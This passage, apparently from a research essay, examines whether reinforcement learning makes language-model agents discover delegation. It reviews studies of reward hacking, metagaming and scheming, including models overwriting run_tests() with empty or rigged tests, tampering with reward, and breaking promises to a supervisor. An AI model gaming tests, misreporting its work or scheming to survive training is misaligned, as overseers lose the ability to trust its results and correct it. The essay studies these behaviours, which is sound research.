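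Planning can make a strategy far more likely, but training still has to sample the strategy before it can reinforce it.

### Thoughts as part of the sampling probability

Call the reasoning text that the policy writes before it acts a thought, z. The probability that the reference policy delegates on a given task is then

p0 = Σ_z P(z) · P(launch | z)

where the sum covers every thought the policy could write, including none at all. A deliberate plan is one term in this sum. If p0 is 10^-9 for a policy that reasons, that figure already includes every attempt in which the policy would have worked out that delegation pays. It also includes planning that never appears in the text, because such planning affects P(launch | z).

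The planning argument is a reason to think that p0 is larger than it looks. Suppose that on a scheduling task the policy produces the idea of using a program to search for a schedule in 1 of 10 attempts. It rates the program as worth writing in 1 of 5 of those attempts, and launches one in 1 of 5 of those. Then p0 is 1 in 250. If the same model launches a search only once in a million attempts without reasoning, a run of 2,000 rollouts would contain about eight delegating rollouts with reasoning and almost certainly none without it.

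But each step can fail. A model that has learned about solvers may not consider using one during a task, or it may conclude that it probably can't write one. Sometimes it correctly concludes that delegation isn't worthwhile. For example, an agent with an hour of computing time has good reason not to train a new model, and better reasoning would make it less likely to try.

Reasoning also affects how well delegation works. Suppose delegation raises the success rate by 0.5 on one task in ten and lowers it by 0.1 on the others. An agent that delegates at random loses 0.04 on average, so training makes delegation rarer. If the agent can tell which tasks benefit from delegation and delegates only those, it gains 0.5 each time. Reasoning could therefore help prevent poor early results from suppressing a useful skill.

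### How the penalty applies to reasoning

The KL penalty covers every token that the policy writes, so it covers reasoning as well as commands. The divergence splits into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(thoughts) + E_z[KL(actions given z)]

The first part measures how much the trained policy's thoughts differ from the reference policy's. The second measures how differently the two policies act after the same thought, averaged over the trained policy's thoughts. In the scheduling example, the thought that a search would help occurs in 1 of 50 attempts, so always having it adds 3.9 nats. Always launching a search after it adds another 1.6 nats, for a total of 5.5. Without reasoning, always launching a search would add 13.8 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.28 with reasoning and 0.69 without, so a reward advantage of 0.5 outweighs the penalty only for the policy that reasons.

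If several thoughts lead to a launch, the policy that always delegates with the lowest KL divergence from the reference policy keeps those thoughts in their original proportions, and its divergence is log(1/p0). Reasoning therefore lowers the penalty only to the extent that the reference policy was already likely to reason its way to delegation.

Exempting reasoning tokens from the penalty would create a loophole. The policy could write whatever text made the reference policy most likely to launch a search. If some text made a launch nearly certain, delegation would incur almost no penalty. The same would be true of any other action that reasoning text could make nearly certain under the reference policy.

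### A habit that spreads before delegation appears

Training can also make delegation more likely without ever sampling it, by reinforcing a thought that tends to precede it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), by the research group Geodesic, gives a simple way to calculate this. The effective reward of a thought is the average reward of the actions that follow it:

R(z) = Σ_a P(a | z) · r(a)

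Training then shifts probability between thoughts just as it does between actions in the earlier models, regardless of which action after a thought led to the reward.

Suppose that in 1 percent of rollouts the agent asks what the grader measures, and that this habit raises the success rate by 0.1, mostly because it leads the agent to check cases that the tests are likely to cover. Suppose also that the agent delegates in 1 of 100,000 rollouts that contain the habit and never otherwise. Then p0 is 10^-7, and at that rate a run of a million rollouts will probably contain no delegation. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, as in the earlier examples, the habit reaches half of all rollouts after about 1,100 updates. Once nearly every rollout contains it, about ten in a million rollouts include delegation.

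A habit that starts at 1 percent can become at most 100 times more common, so this process alone can raise a strategy's probability from 10^-9 only to 10^-7. A KL penalty also limits the increase. With a gain of 0.1, the habit becomes the majority behavior at the regularized optimum only if β is below about 0.022. But once the habit is established for other reasons, always delegating adds 11.5 nats of divergence instead of the original 16.1.

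A general habit has an advantage over a narrow one because many tasks can reinforce it. *Physics of RL* (2026) models this by dividing rollouts into those that use reasoning about reward and those that use task-specific skills. Each kind has its own success rate, which improves with use, and gains on one task partly carry over to others. On a single task, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it starts with a higher success rate or improves faster. With many tasks, even an initially very rare habit can come to dominate, and the number of tasks required grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity.

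This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. One commenter objected that the model includes no penalty for learning the habit. If reasoning about reward works only when the agent already has the specific skill, training might do better by improving that skill instead. The post proposes experiments to measure these quantities but doesn't report any.

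Such a habit has spread during real training runs. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied part of the reinforcement learning behind o3, one of the company's reasoning models, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario the model is in. It became more common during training in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. In one test it rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

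Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments during the same period, so metagaming probably did not spread because of successful hacks. This fits the idea that training can reinforce a thought long before it rewards a particular strategy the thought might lead to. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not test whether rollouts with metagaming earned more reward, so the cause of the increase remains uncertain. After later safety training, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent of samples on an impossible coding task, but from 54.9 to 2.7 percent on a test about falsifying logs. The researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way in the second test or had only stopped writing it down.

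### Why an agent need not pursue reward

An agent that deliberately seeks the most reward would be the most likely to find delegation by planning. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, which he calls "reward optimizers". He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

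Turner starts by describing the update rule in these algorithms. Reward is a number that determines how the training update changes the policy, and the algorithm doesn't require the policy to represent or want that number.

The next premise is that the update strengthens what the agent did in the situations where it earned reward. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to recognize trash, pick it up and carry it. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Turner later withdrew that wording because it is not true in general, and revised the essay to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

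Turner concludes that a robot that learns about the button has no reason to press it. Training has never rewarded the robot for pressing the button or for planning to get reward, so its decisions won't aim at reward. This step is weaker than the first two because it depends on how the robot's past learning generalizes to an option it has never tried.

Turner also answers two arguments on the other side. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning reaches the best policy, but they assume that the algorithm takes account of every state and action, and a real agent never tries most of what it could do. Turner also replies that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness but people mostly want other things. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward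 only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

Turner's argument undermines the inference that an agent will delegate because delegating would earn the most reward. But an agent can delegate without wanting reward. If training has made the robot care about clean floors, it may build a second robot because that gets more floors clean. Delegation is useful for almost any goal that takes a lot of work, so an agent whose goal is to complete its task could still arrive at delegation by planning.

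One strong reply to Turner is that a language model has been pretrained on text about reward functions, graders and reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the trash robot starts with no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. In the decomposition, the language model's P(z) for thoughts about reward is therefore already above zero. In the essay, Turner acknowledges not having analyzed how starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations.

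The reply is stronger when training tasks vary, because trying to score well works on every task, while seeking red objects fails on tasks without any. Turner accepts that a broad set of tasks might reinforce reasoning about reward more widely than any narrow skill, but adds that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

In the later paper *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on many environments they knew to be hackable, and the model became willing to tamper with its own reward function. This is compatible with Turner's account of the mechanism, because the training had repeatedly rewarded cheating. But it counts against his expectation that agents would rarely generalize from such rewards to seeking reward itself.

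A policy that can reason about its training may also avoid trying a strategy, which keeps training from reinforcing it.

### Which motivations training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a framework that covers both sides of this dispute. It defines a motivation as a tendency to choose actions that the AI model expects to lead to some result. A motivation gains influence if the actions it favors cause training to strengthen it. How common it becomes also depends on how likely it was to begin with, much as a conclusion in Bayesian reasoning depends on both the evidence and the prior.

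They identify three kinds of motivation that would do as well as possible under such selection. The first is seeking reward, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over the model's later behavior. The second is scheming, where the model seeks high reward to survive training and pursue a long-term goal later. The third is a patchwork of narrow drives that together produce high-reward behavior on the training tasks. The motivation the developers intended is usually not among the three, because a flawed reward is sometimes higher for other behavior.

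Whether a model discovers delegation depends most on whether its motivations are general or narrow. A model that seeks reward or schemes might launch a search program in a kind of task where it has never delegated, because it expects a better score. A model with a collection of narrow drives would do so only if one of them happened to prompt it. Mallen and Shlegeris expect general motivations to gain influence whenever the model meets a new environment, has no suitable narrow drive and still knows what would score well. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one narrow drive for each may be enough.

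They also stress that real models fall well short of the best possible behavior. Many models probably never learn certain reward hacks that selection would favor, because they never try them during training. If training penalizes a crude hack a few times early on, the model may never try a subtler version that would have worked.

When two motivations produce equally good behavior in training, the more common one tends to become dominant, as with competing strategies. In Geodesic's simulations, the success rates didn't show which motivation was becoming dominant, and with small batches, chance in the first few updates could change the result. The simulated policies had only three options, so the simulations illustrate the mechanism but don't establish how strong it is in a language model.

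Mallen and Shlegeris's framework is least reliable for agents that think a great deal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that the framework leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect a model's motivations. The reasoning ability that lets an agent find a new strategy may also lead it to adopt different goals.

### Changing what a model has read

The pretraining reply to Turner implies that the text a model is pretrained on should affect how often it reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of documents, one about a fictional Claude that always hacks its reward when it can and the other about a Claude that never does. The documents discussed reward hacking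 but contained no demonstrations of it. The researchers then continued pretraining several models on one set or the other, making three passes over either 149.9 million tokens of pro-hacking documents or 92.3 million tokens of anti-hacking ones.

They then gave the models office-style tasks that slightly encouraged cutting corners, along with a few examples of good behavior. Other models judged how often the responses hacked the task and how often the written reasoning was aimed at getting reward.

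| Model and measure | No added documents | Pro-hacking documents | Anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In the largest model, the pro-hacking documents made reasoning about reward about 15 times as common but only doubled the rate of hacking. Most of the original hacking had involved no such reasoning, and at least a third of the added reasoning led to no additional hack. The anti-hacking documents also made the largest model reason about reward more often, yet it hacked less. The researchers attribute this to some of these documents presenting following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward. Reasoning about reward can therefore lead to better or worse behavior, depending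 on what the model believes earns reward.

The results were less consistent across the other models. The pro-hacking documents did not increase hacking in the second-largest model, and the researchers could not identify why. The anti-hacking documents did not reduce hacking in the smallest model.

After a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the researchers also gave Haiku models programming problems with grading code that the models' answers could overwrite. The model with no added documents tried to overwrite this code in 0.02 percent of cases, and the one with pro-hacking documents in 0.09 percent. At these rates, the expected number of attempts in a run of 2,000 rollouts would be 0.4 without the documents and 1.8 with them, so the documents alone could determine whether a short run samples the behavior at all. Only the model with pro-hacking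 documents succeeded, in 0.03 percent of cases.

More realistic post-training brought overwriting back to about zero and left only small effects on subtler behavior. But another experiment showed that the documents still influenced what later training reinforced. After supervised training made reasoning about reward rare, the researchers trained the models in a simple environment that rewarded both honest and hacking solutions. All the models learned to hack more, and those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Anthropic researchers later used such documents, with descriptions of hacks, before training a model in production coding environments.

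Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how far a model acts on its beliefs about the grader by training two copies of it on different documents, about 20 million tokens for each copy. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Setting the grader against the leadership matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

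In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish a coding task without it. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint (saved copies of the model) from o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent.

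The 87 percent was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents, so the documents did little to make it break promises, though they could make it stop. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also drew attention to honesty, which would lower all the rates. The late checkpoint also followed the grader more than the early one did on simple matters of coding style, while its response to conflicts between other authorities changed little.

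For planned delegation, these results bear on P(launch | z), the chance that the agent acts on the strategy once it has thought of it. If reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to do what it predicts the grader will reward, then a model that predicts a search program would score better should become more likely to launch one. Højmark and colleagues also expect models with a better understanding of their situation to discover reward-seeking more readily from the same amount of training. However, their tests had the model choose between options it could already carry out, so they provide little evidence about whether it would think of a strategy it rarely uses.

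## Training runs that gave agents the means to delegate

Since late 2025, several groups have trained language models in environments where the model can launch subagents. These runs are the most direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes agents delegate, and the trained agents do. But the groups deliberately encouraged delegation with prompts, demonstrations, purpose-built tasks or extra reward. How strongly each run suggests that reinforcement learning can discover delegation depends on how often the model delegated before training and how much of any increase came from the task's own reward.

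### Kimi K2.5's orchestrator

Moonshot AI trained the model in *Kimi K2.5* to run what the company calls an agent swarm. The main agent, or orchestrator, has tools for searching, browsing and programming, plus two for delegation. One creates a subagent with a name and instructions, and the other assigns it a task. Subagents can work in parallel, and each returns a single message.

Only the orchestrator learns, while the subagents are frozen copies of earlier checkpoints. Training leaves the subagents' trajectories out of the objective and treats their messages as observations from the environment. Moonshot chose this design because the final answer can be correct even when some subagents did poor work, and because training both roles together would likely be unstable. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains an orchestrator around frozen helpers for similar reasons.

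This design also leaves the subagents' tokens out of the KL penalty, even though Moonshot could have computed their probabilities.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish + r_perf

The first part of the reward, r_parallel, encourages launching subagents. The second, r_finish, rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The third, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. Moonshot reduces the weights on the first two, λ1 and λ2, to zero during training so that only r_perf remains at the end.

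The launching bonus is meant to prevent serial collapse, a local optimum in which the orchestrator does all the work itself because early failures with subagents suppress delegation before it becomes useful. Suppose that in the two-option model, direct work succeeds 50 percent of the time and early delegation succeeds 20 percent of the time. A launching bonus of 0.4 turns delegation's disadvantage of 0.3 into an advantage of 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, delegation then rises from 1 percent of rollouts to half of them in about 1,100 updates, and the agent practices delegating as it does.

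Like a novelty bonus, the launching bonus can't help a policy that never launches anything. It also creates the opposite problem to serial collapse. Because launches themselves earn reward, the orchestrator launches many subagents without dividing the task usefully, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. Rewarding finished subtasks reduces the incentive to do this, but until the bonuses reach zero, an orchestrator could still earn reward by assigning subtasks that are trivial to finish.

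### Tasks and budgets that favor a swarm

Moonshot also built tasks that suit delegation. Some require searching many independent sources, and others involve several lines of reasoning that come together late. A single agent can hardly finish these tasks within its limits on steps and tool calls, so a rollout that succeeds by delegating stands out in its group and gets a large advantage. The task prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel, but in the published evaluation setup, the description of the assignment tool includes advice to launch several agents at once whenever possible.

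The step limit favors delegation too, because it counts critical steps:

critical steps = Σ_t (S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t))

Here t indexes the stages of a rollout, S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, and S_sub,i is the number taken by subagent i. Of the subagents in each stage, only the slowest counts toward the budget. If the orchestrator uses one step to launch ten subagents and each takes 20 steps, the subagents do 200 steps of work, but the stage uses only 21 steps of the budget. An agent doing the same work alone would use 200. Like the KL penalty, this budget omits most of the delegated work.

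During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. The finished swarm beat the same model working alone on all three benchmarks where Moonshot compared them, scoring 78.4 percent to 60.6 on BrowseComp, 79.0 to 72.7 on WideSearch, and 58.3 to 41.6 on an internal set designed to reward dividing up the work. The BrowseComp comparison overstates what subagents add, because a single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9 percent, achieving most of the gain without delegation. The swarm could also take far more steps, since each subagent was allowed up to 100.

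Moonshot does not report a run without the bonuses, so nobody outside the company can tell whether launching would have spread without them. Later in training, parallel work kept increasing as the bonus weights λ1 and λ2 fell, which suggests that task reward can sustain delegation once the agent is good at it. But Moonshot doesn't show how long training continued after the bonuses had gone, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that an orchestrator can go back to never launching anything as such bonuses decay.

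Kimi K2.5, the trained model, does seem to launch subagents readily. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, though Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. One would expect a policy that was once rewarded for parallel work to keep favoring it, but the benchmark did not include a version of Kimi K2.5 from before that training. It also forbids the main agent from doing the task itself, so it measures how models delegate rather than whether they choose to.

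### An agent that launches copies of itself

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026) trained a single policy that can launch copies of itself, which can launch further copies. The agent acts by writing Python and launches a copy by calling a function, so it can start copies in a loop, run them in parallel or pass one copy's output to another. All the copies learn, unlike Kimi K2.5's subagents.

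Each copy's reward is

R = s + λ · (average success of the copies it launched)

where s is its success at its own task and λ sets the size of the delegation bonus. The bonus is zero for a copy that launches nothing. The researchers set λ to zero on two of their three main tasks. On TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game with invented recipes, they did so because the initial model already solved a few tasks by delegating. They also used no bonus on DeepDive, a set of questions that require chains of web searches. On Oolong-Real, which asks about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, they used λ = 0.4 to help training get started.

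| Task | λ | Single agent | Agent that can launch copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, 8,000-token context | 0 | 24% | 95% |
| TextCraft-Synth, 40,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in testing | 0 | 73% | 96% |
| DeepDive | 0 | 24% | 40% |
| Oolong-Real (average reward) | 0.4 | 0.203 | 0.320 |

The second row is the most informative because the single agent had enough context to do every task. It succeeded only 20 percent of the time on the hardest crafting tasks, compared with 88 percent for the delegating agent. Even with 25 tries at each hard task, the single agent solved only 48 percent of them at least once. The DeepDive result is weaker because the difference was 20 correct answers against 12 on 50 test questions.

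The runs with λ = 0 are good evidence that training can make an agent delegate well without rewarding it for delegating, but they are weaker evidence of spontaneous delegation because the prompts encouraged it. The crafting game's prompt described delegating intermediate ingredients as "highly recommended" and suggested that subagents delegate further. The DeepDive prompt included an instruction to make effective use of subagents. The prompts for the single agents contained no such advice. On DeepDive, the model that judged the subtasks could also fail a copy of the agent for wasteful delegation, so the reward did not depend only on correct answers.

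On Oolong-Real, the agent had even stronger encouragement to delegate. The prompt told it to divide long transcripts among subagents, and the researchers report no run without the bonus. Even so, between about steps 40 and 80 the agent began printing the whole transcript, which overflowed its context, before it went back to splitting the text up. The policy evidently still sampled the better strategy often enough to recover it.

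### Sparse reward and a bonus that backfired

Gandhi and colleagues also used the crafting game to test directly how much delegation depends on detailed feedback. Each copy got credit for its own subtask under dense reward, while under sparse reward every copy got the result of the original task. They ran each version with and without a weighting that gives every level of the tree equal influence, so that the many subagents at the lower levels don't dominate the update. After 100 training steps on medium-difficulty tasks, the success rates were as follows.

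| Reward | With weighting | Without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Sparse | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Dense reward helped, but an agent trained only on the final result still reached 0.79. As expected from the earlier analysis of credit assignment, a single final score can be enough to train a whole tree of agents, at least when the agent already delegates sometimes.

A second experiment set λ to 0.4 and compared two forms of the bonus. One used the average success of the launched copies, as in the formula, and the other used the number that succeeded. With the count-based bonus, the agent learned to launch many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The number of copies and the time per training step grew out of control, and the success rate fell sharply after step 40. Training stayed stable with the average-based bonus.

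The difference comes from how large the bonus can grow relative to the reward for solving the task, which is 1. With a count-based bonus, three trivial subtasks earn 1.2 and ten earn 4. An averaged bonus can't exceed 0.4, however many copies the agent launches. The agent can still earn the full 0.4 with a single trivial subtask, so averaging limits the reward for trivial delegation but doesn't eliminate it.

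This is a rare published case of training making an agent delegate more than its designers wanted. The agent's success rate began to fall after only about 5,000 rollouts, with 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. Each additional launch immediately earned reward, so the agent could work up to dozens of launches by adding one at a time.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, later repeated this kind of recursive training and tested a different reward for delegation. For each launch in a successful rollout, they rewarded the agent in proportion to the share of the tree's end points below that launch. They used the crafting game and a set of text games that require several agents to coordinate.

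| Method | Crafting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, alone | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| Untrained model, able to launch copies | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Single agent trained with GRPO | 29.0% | 39.3% |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| The same, plus the delegation reward | 68.9% | 51.3% |

Before training, the ability to launch copies raised scores by three or four percentage points. After training, it raised them by about 40 points on crafting and 13 on coordination. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to delegate well. The extra reward for delegation did not raise the average here. In the researchers' own method, where the agent also learns to write criteria for judging its subagents, the same reward raised the coordination score from 60.3 to 65.1 percent and left crafting almost unchanged.

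### Teaching delegation by example

Other groups showed the model examples of delegation before reinforcement learning began. In *The Era of Agentic Organization*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to split its reasoning among workers, using text commands to start a worker and later collect its result. Existing text rarely contains exchanges in this format. To fix this poor coverage, they had GPT-4o write examples and trained the model to imitate them.

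In most of its examples, GPT-4o either ran one worker at a time or started all the workers and then collected all the results. The researchers worried that starting with so little variety would limit later exploration, so they generated random sequences of commands and asked GPT-4o to follow them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and a higher average number of active workers. They capped the second reward because running more workers is usually easier than getting the answer right, which creates the same risk of spurious parallelism.

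Training a model to imitate examples can make it delegate often without making the delegation useful. In *COLLATOR* (2026), a model trained only this way produced valid plans for its helpers but did worse than the strongest single agent on all three test sets. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy on those sets by 10.2, 11.8 and 5.9 percentage points.

Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to assign work to frozen models, some of them far more capable, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The small model first imitated 61,201 rollouts from a stronger orchestrator, then practiced on 2,976 questions that both its teacher and an early version of itself had failed. A correct answer earned up to 1, and a failed rollout could still earn up to 0.10 for a well-formed plan that assigned work to helpers. All eight rollouts in a group may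 fail, but the small reward still provides a training signal, so the model can learn to write valid assignments even when none of them leads to a correct answer.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, came closest to the situation in the theory. They trained a main agent and its subagents together, rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, and applied a KL penalty to both roles. Their method, LEAD-RL, also uses a judge to label each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful, so that a helpful report can't lose credit because the team failed and a harmful one can't gain credit because the team succeeded.

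Before any training, the model scored 59.0 percent on BrowseComp working alone and 58.0 percent when it could use subagents. After all the training, it scored 66.5 percent alone and 73.5 percent with subagents. The option to delegate therefore did not help the initial model, as would be expected of an agent at risk of serial collapse.

The change came from supervised training on examples, which taught the model to delegate and brought it to 72.5 percent with subagents before reinforcement learning began. LEAD-RL added one point, which is within sampling error for a test of 1,266 questions. Two simpler versions of reinforcement learning ended slightly below the supervised model. Training only the main agent reached 70.4 percent, and giving every subagent the team's result as its credit reached 71.0 percent. LEAD-RL had a much clearer effect on how the model delegated, cutting the critical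 steps per question from 403 to 244 without any reward for speed.

### Outcome reward with only a tool

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of outcome reward. The agent can open a branch, work on a subtask there and return to the main thread with a summary, after which the details of the branch disappear from its context. The same policy runs both the main thread and the branches. Training started from an ordinary instruction-trained model, with no imitation stage and no KL penalty.

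| Agent and training | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| No branches, untrained | 28.6% | 43.6% |
| Branches, untrained | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Branches, outcome reward only | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Branches, outcome reward and penalties | 62.0% | 58.0% |

All four agents had a context of 32,768 tokens. The penalties in the last row discouraged long main threads, straying from a branch's assigned subtask, and failed tool calls. When the main thread grew too long, its tokens lost credit unless they belonged to a turn that opened a branch, so the penalty works much like a bonus for delegating.

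The researchers concluded that outcome reward alone was not enough. Without the penalties, the agent filled its main thread with long operations, or opened a branch and then did the rest of the task inside it. But outcome reward alone produced about three quarters of the improvement on web research and more than four fifths on software repair. The penalties added eight correct answers out of 150 on the web research test and eight out of 500 on the software repair test, and these gains could easily be chance.

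Branching already raised the untrained model's score on web research by 13 points, so the model did not have to learn through training how to benefit from it. The context was also small enough that an agent that never branched would run out of room on long tasks. Outcome reward was enough to develop delegation in a model that could delegate from the start and had an obvious need to.

The table below lists what encouraged delegation in each run besides the reward for doing the task.

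| Run | Tools, tasks and prompts | Examples to imitate | Reward tied to delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | Launch tools; tasks too long for one agent | None described | For launches and finished subtasks, fading to zero |
| Gandhi and colleagues, crafting and DeepDive | Launch function; prompt recommends using it | None | No bonus |
| Gandhi and colleagues, Oolong-Real | Launch function; prompt prescribes using it | None | λ = 0.4 |
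| Sun and colleagues, outcome reward only | Branch tool; small context | None | None |
| Chi and colleagues | Commands for starting workers | Written by GPT-4o | For active workers, with a cap |
| Cui and colleagues | Pool of capable helpers | 61,201 rollouts | Up to 0.10 for a valid plan in a failed rollout |
| Wu and colleagues | Launch tool | Supervised training first | None |

Every run in the table gave the agent a ready-made way to delegate. Only the runs in the second and fourth rows used outcome reward without examples or a bonus, and in both, the model already delegated before training.

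### How little the KL penalty mattered

None of these runs tests whether a KL penalty hinders or encourages delegation. Gandhi and colleagues used an objective that limits the weight of each token's update and mention no KL term, and Sun and colleagues turned the penalty off. Kimi K2.5's penalty uses a reference policy that changes during training, so it sets no lasting limit on how far the model can drift from its starting point.

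Cui and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used a reference policy in the usual way, but set the KL coefficient to 0.001. At that setting, the reward advantage of 0.07 that Wu and colleagues measured after training would offset the penalty for up to 70 nats of divergence. A launch that the reference policy made once in a million attempts would add only 13.8 nats. If the reference in each case was the model already trained on examples, as is common, launching would have carried almost no penalty anyway.

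The two runs differ in what the penalty covers. Wu and colleagues applied it to the subagents' tokens as well as the main agent's. In Uno-Orchestra, the helpers were outside models, so the penalty did not cover their tokens. Comparing the two designs at a much higher coefficient would directly test whether agents delegate to escape the penalty, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

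### Using an optimizer and inventing one

The supplied launch tool made the largest difference to what these agents had to discover. The published sparse-reward and branching experiments each used about 12,800 rollouts of the original tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a launch command in its prompt uses it in 1 of 20 attempts, and that without the command it would write its own code to start another model in 1 of a million. A run of 12,800 rollouts would then contain about 640 launches with the command and most likely none without it. A strategy must occur in at least 1 of about 4,300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of appearing even once in a run of that length.

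The helpers were also competent from the start. A subagent in Kimi K2.5 could already search the web, and a copy of the crafting agent could craft simple items. The agent had to learn when to launch a helper, what to tell it and how to use its answer. An agent that trains a new model also has to make that model competent.

Finally, the designers wanted delegation and changed their methods when it failed to appear or took a harmful form. Moonshot added a bonus to counter serial collapse, and Chi and colleagues added examples. Because of such corrections, published successes are a biased sample of what training does without intervention. Serial collapse is more informative than the successes because it shows that agents still tended to work alone when they had tools to launch other agents and tasks suited to delegation.

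One of Moonshot's examples is relevant to agents that have to write their own optimizer. A user gives Kimi K2.5 a picture of a maze and asks it to help an ant through. The model has a Python interpreter but no ready-made maze solver, so it converts the picture to a grid and writes a breadth-first search, which finds a path of 3,288 points. Moonshot picked the example, so we can't tell from it how often the model does this, but it suggests that such a model can readily write short search programs.

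The single agent on Oolong-Real had Python but no way to launch a copy of itself. Its prompt included advice to read the transcript and to rely on programmatic matching only if it was certain that this would work. But the transcript was too long for its context, and training on outcome reward led it to rely almost entirely on string-matching scripts a few lines long, which were often wrong. The better solution needed a second agent to help read the transcript.

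## Reward hacking by coding agents as evidence

Coding agents usually earn reward when their code passes a set of tests, but they can often pass without doing the task. An agent can edit or delete the tests, make the test program exit early with a code that means success, hard-code the expected answers to the visible test inputs, or find and copy a leaked solution. Solutions leak because, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, developers usually build these tasks from bug fixes in public repositories. If they don't remove the later history from their copy of the repository, it still contains the fix.

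Reward hacking of this kind is evidence about delegation because both are indirect routes to reward, and agents have hacked rewards in training runs even though nobody wanted them to. But only hacks that emerge during training can show that training discovers such routes. A finished model that cheats in an evaluation may have learned to cheat in training, or it may be drawing on its pretraining text or following a hint in the evaluation's instructions.

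### A loophole that a small model found by itself

In many experiments on reward hacking during training, researchers tell the model about the hack beforehand. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built environments where the model is not told. In one, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on programming puzzles. Each run used GRPO for 400 updates of 256 rollouts each, and they repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

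The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace that function. If the model defined its own run_tests(), the environment ran that version instead. Passing either version earned a reward of 3.0, and code that compiled earned another 0.5, so a hack never earned more than a correct solution.

The model learned to overwrite the tests with an empty test function, with tests that agreed with its own wrong answers, or with code that printed the results without checking them. In an earlier version of this environment, the untrained model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in only 0.09 percent of attempts. The hack became common after 80 to 100 training updates. After 200 updates, the model hacked on about 79 percent of new problems, and on another 14 percent it solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway.

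With batches of 256 rollouts, the starting rate implies about one attempted hack every four updates, and about 23 in the first 100 updates. A couple of dozen examples were therefore probably enough to get the hack started. Hacking was much rarer at the start here than in the test-writing experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, where the untrained model already wrote somewhat narrow tests.

The model learned to hack partly because the puzzles were hard. Its average pass@16 on the training problems was 20 percent, so in many groups every honest attempt failed and a successful hack earned more reward than any of them. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, the model hacked less.

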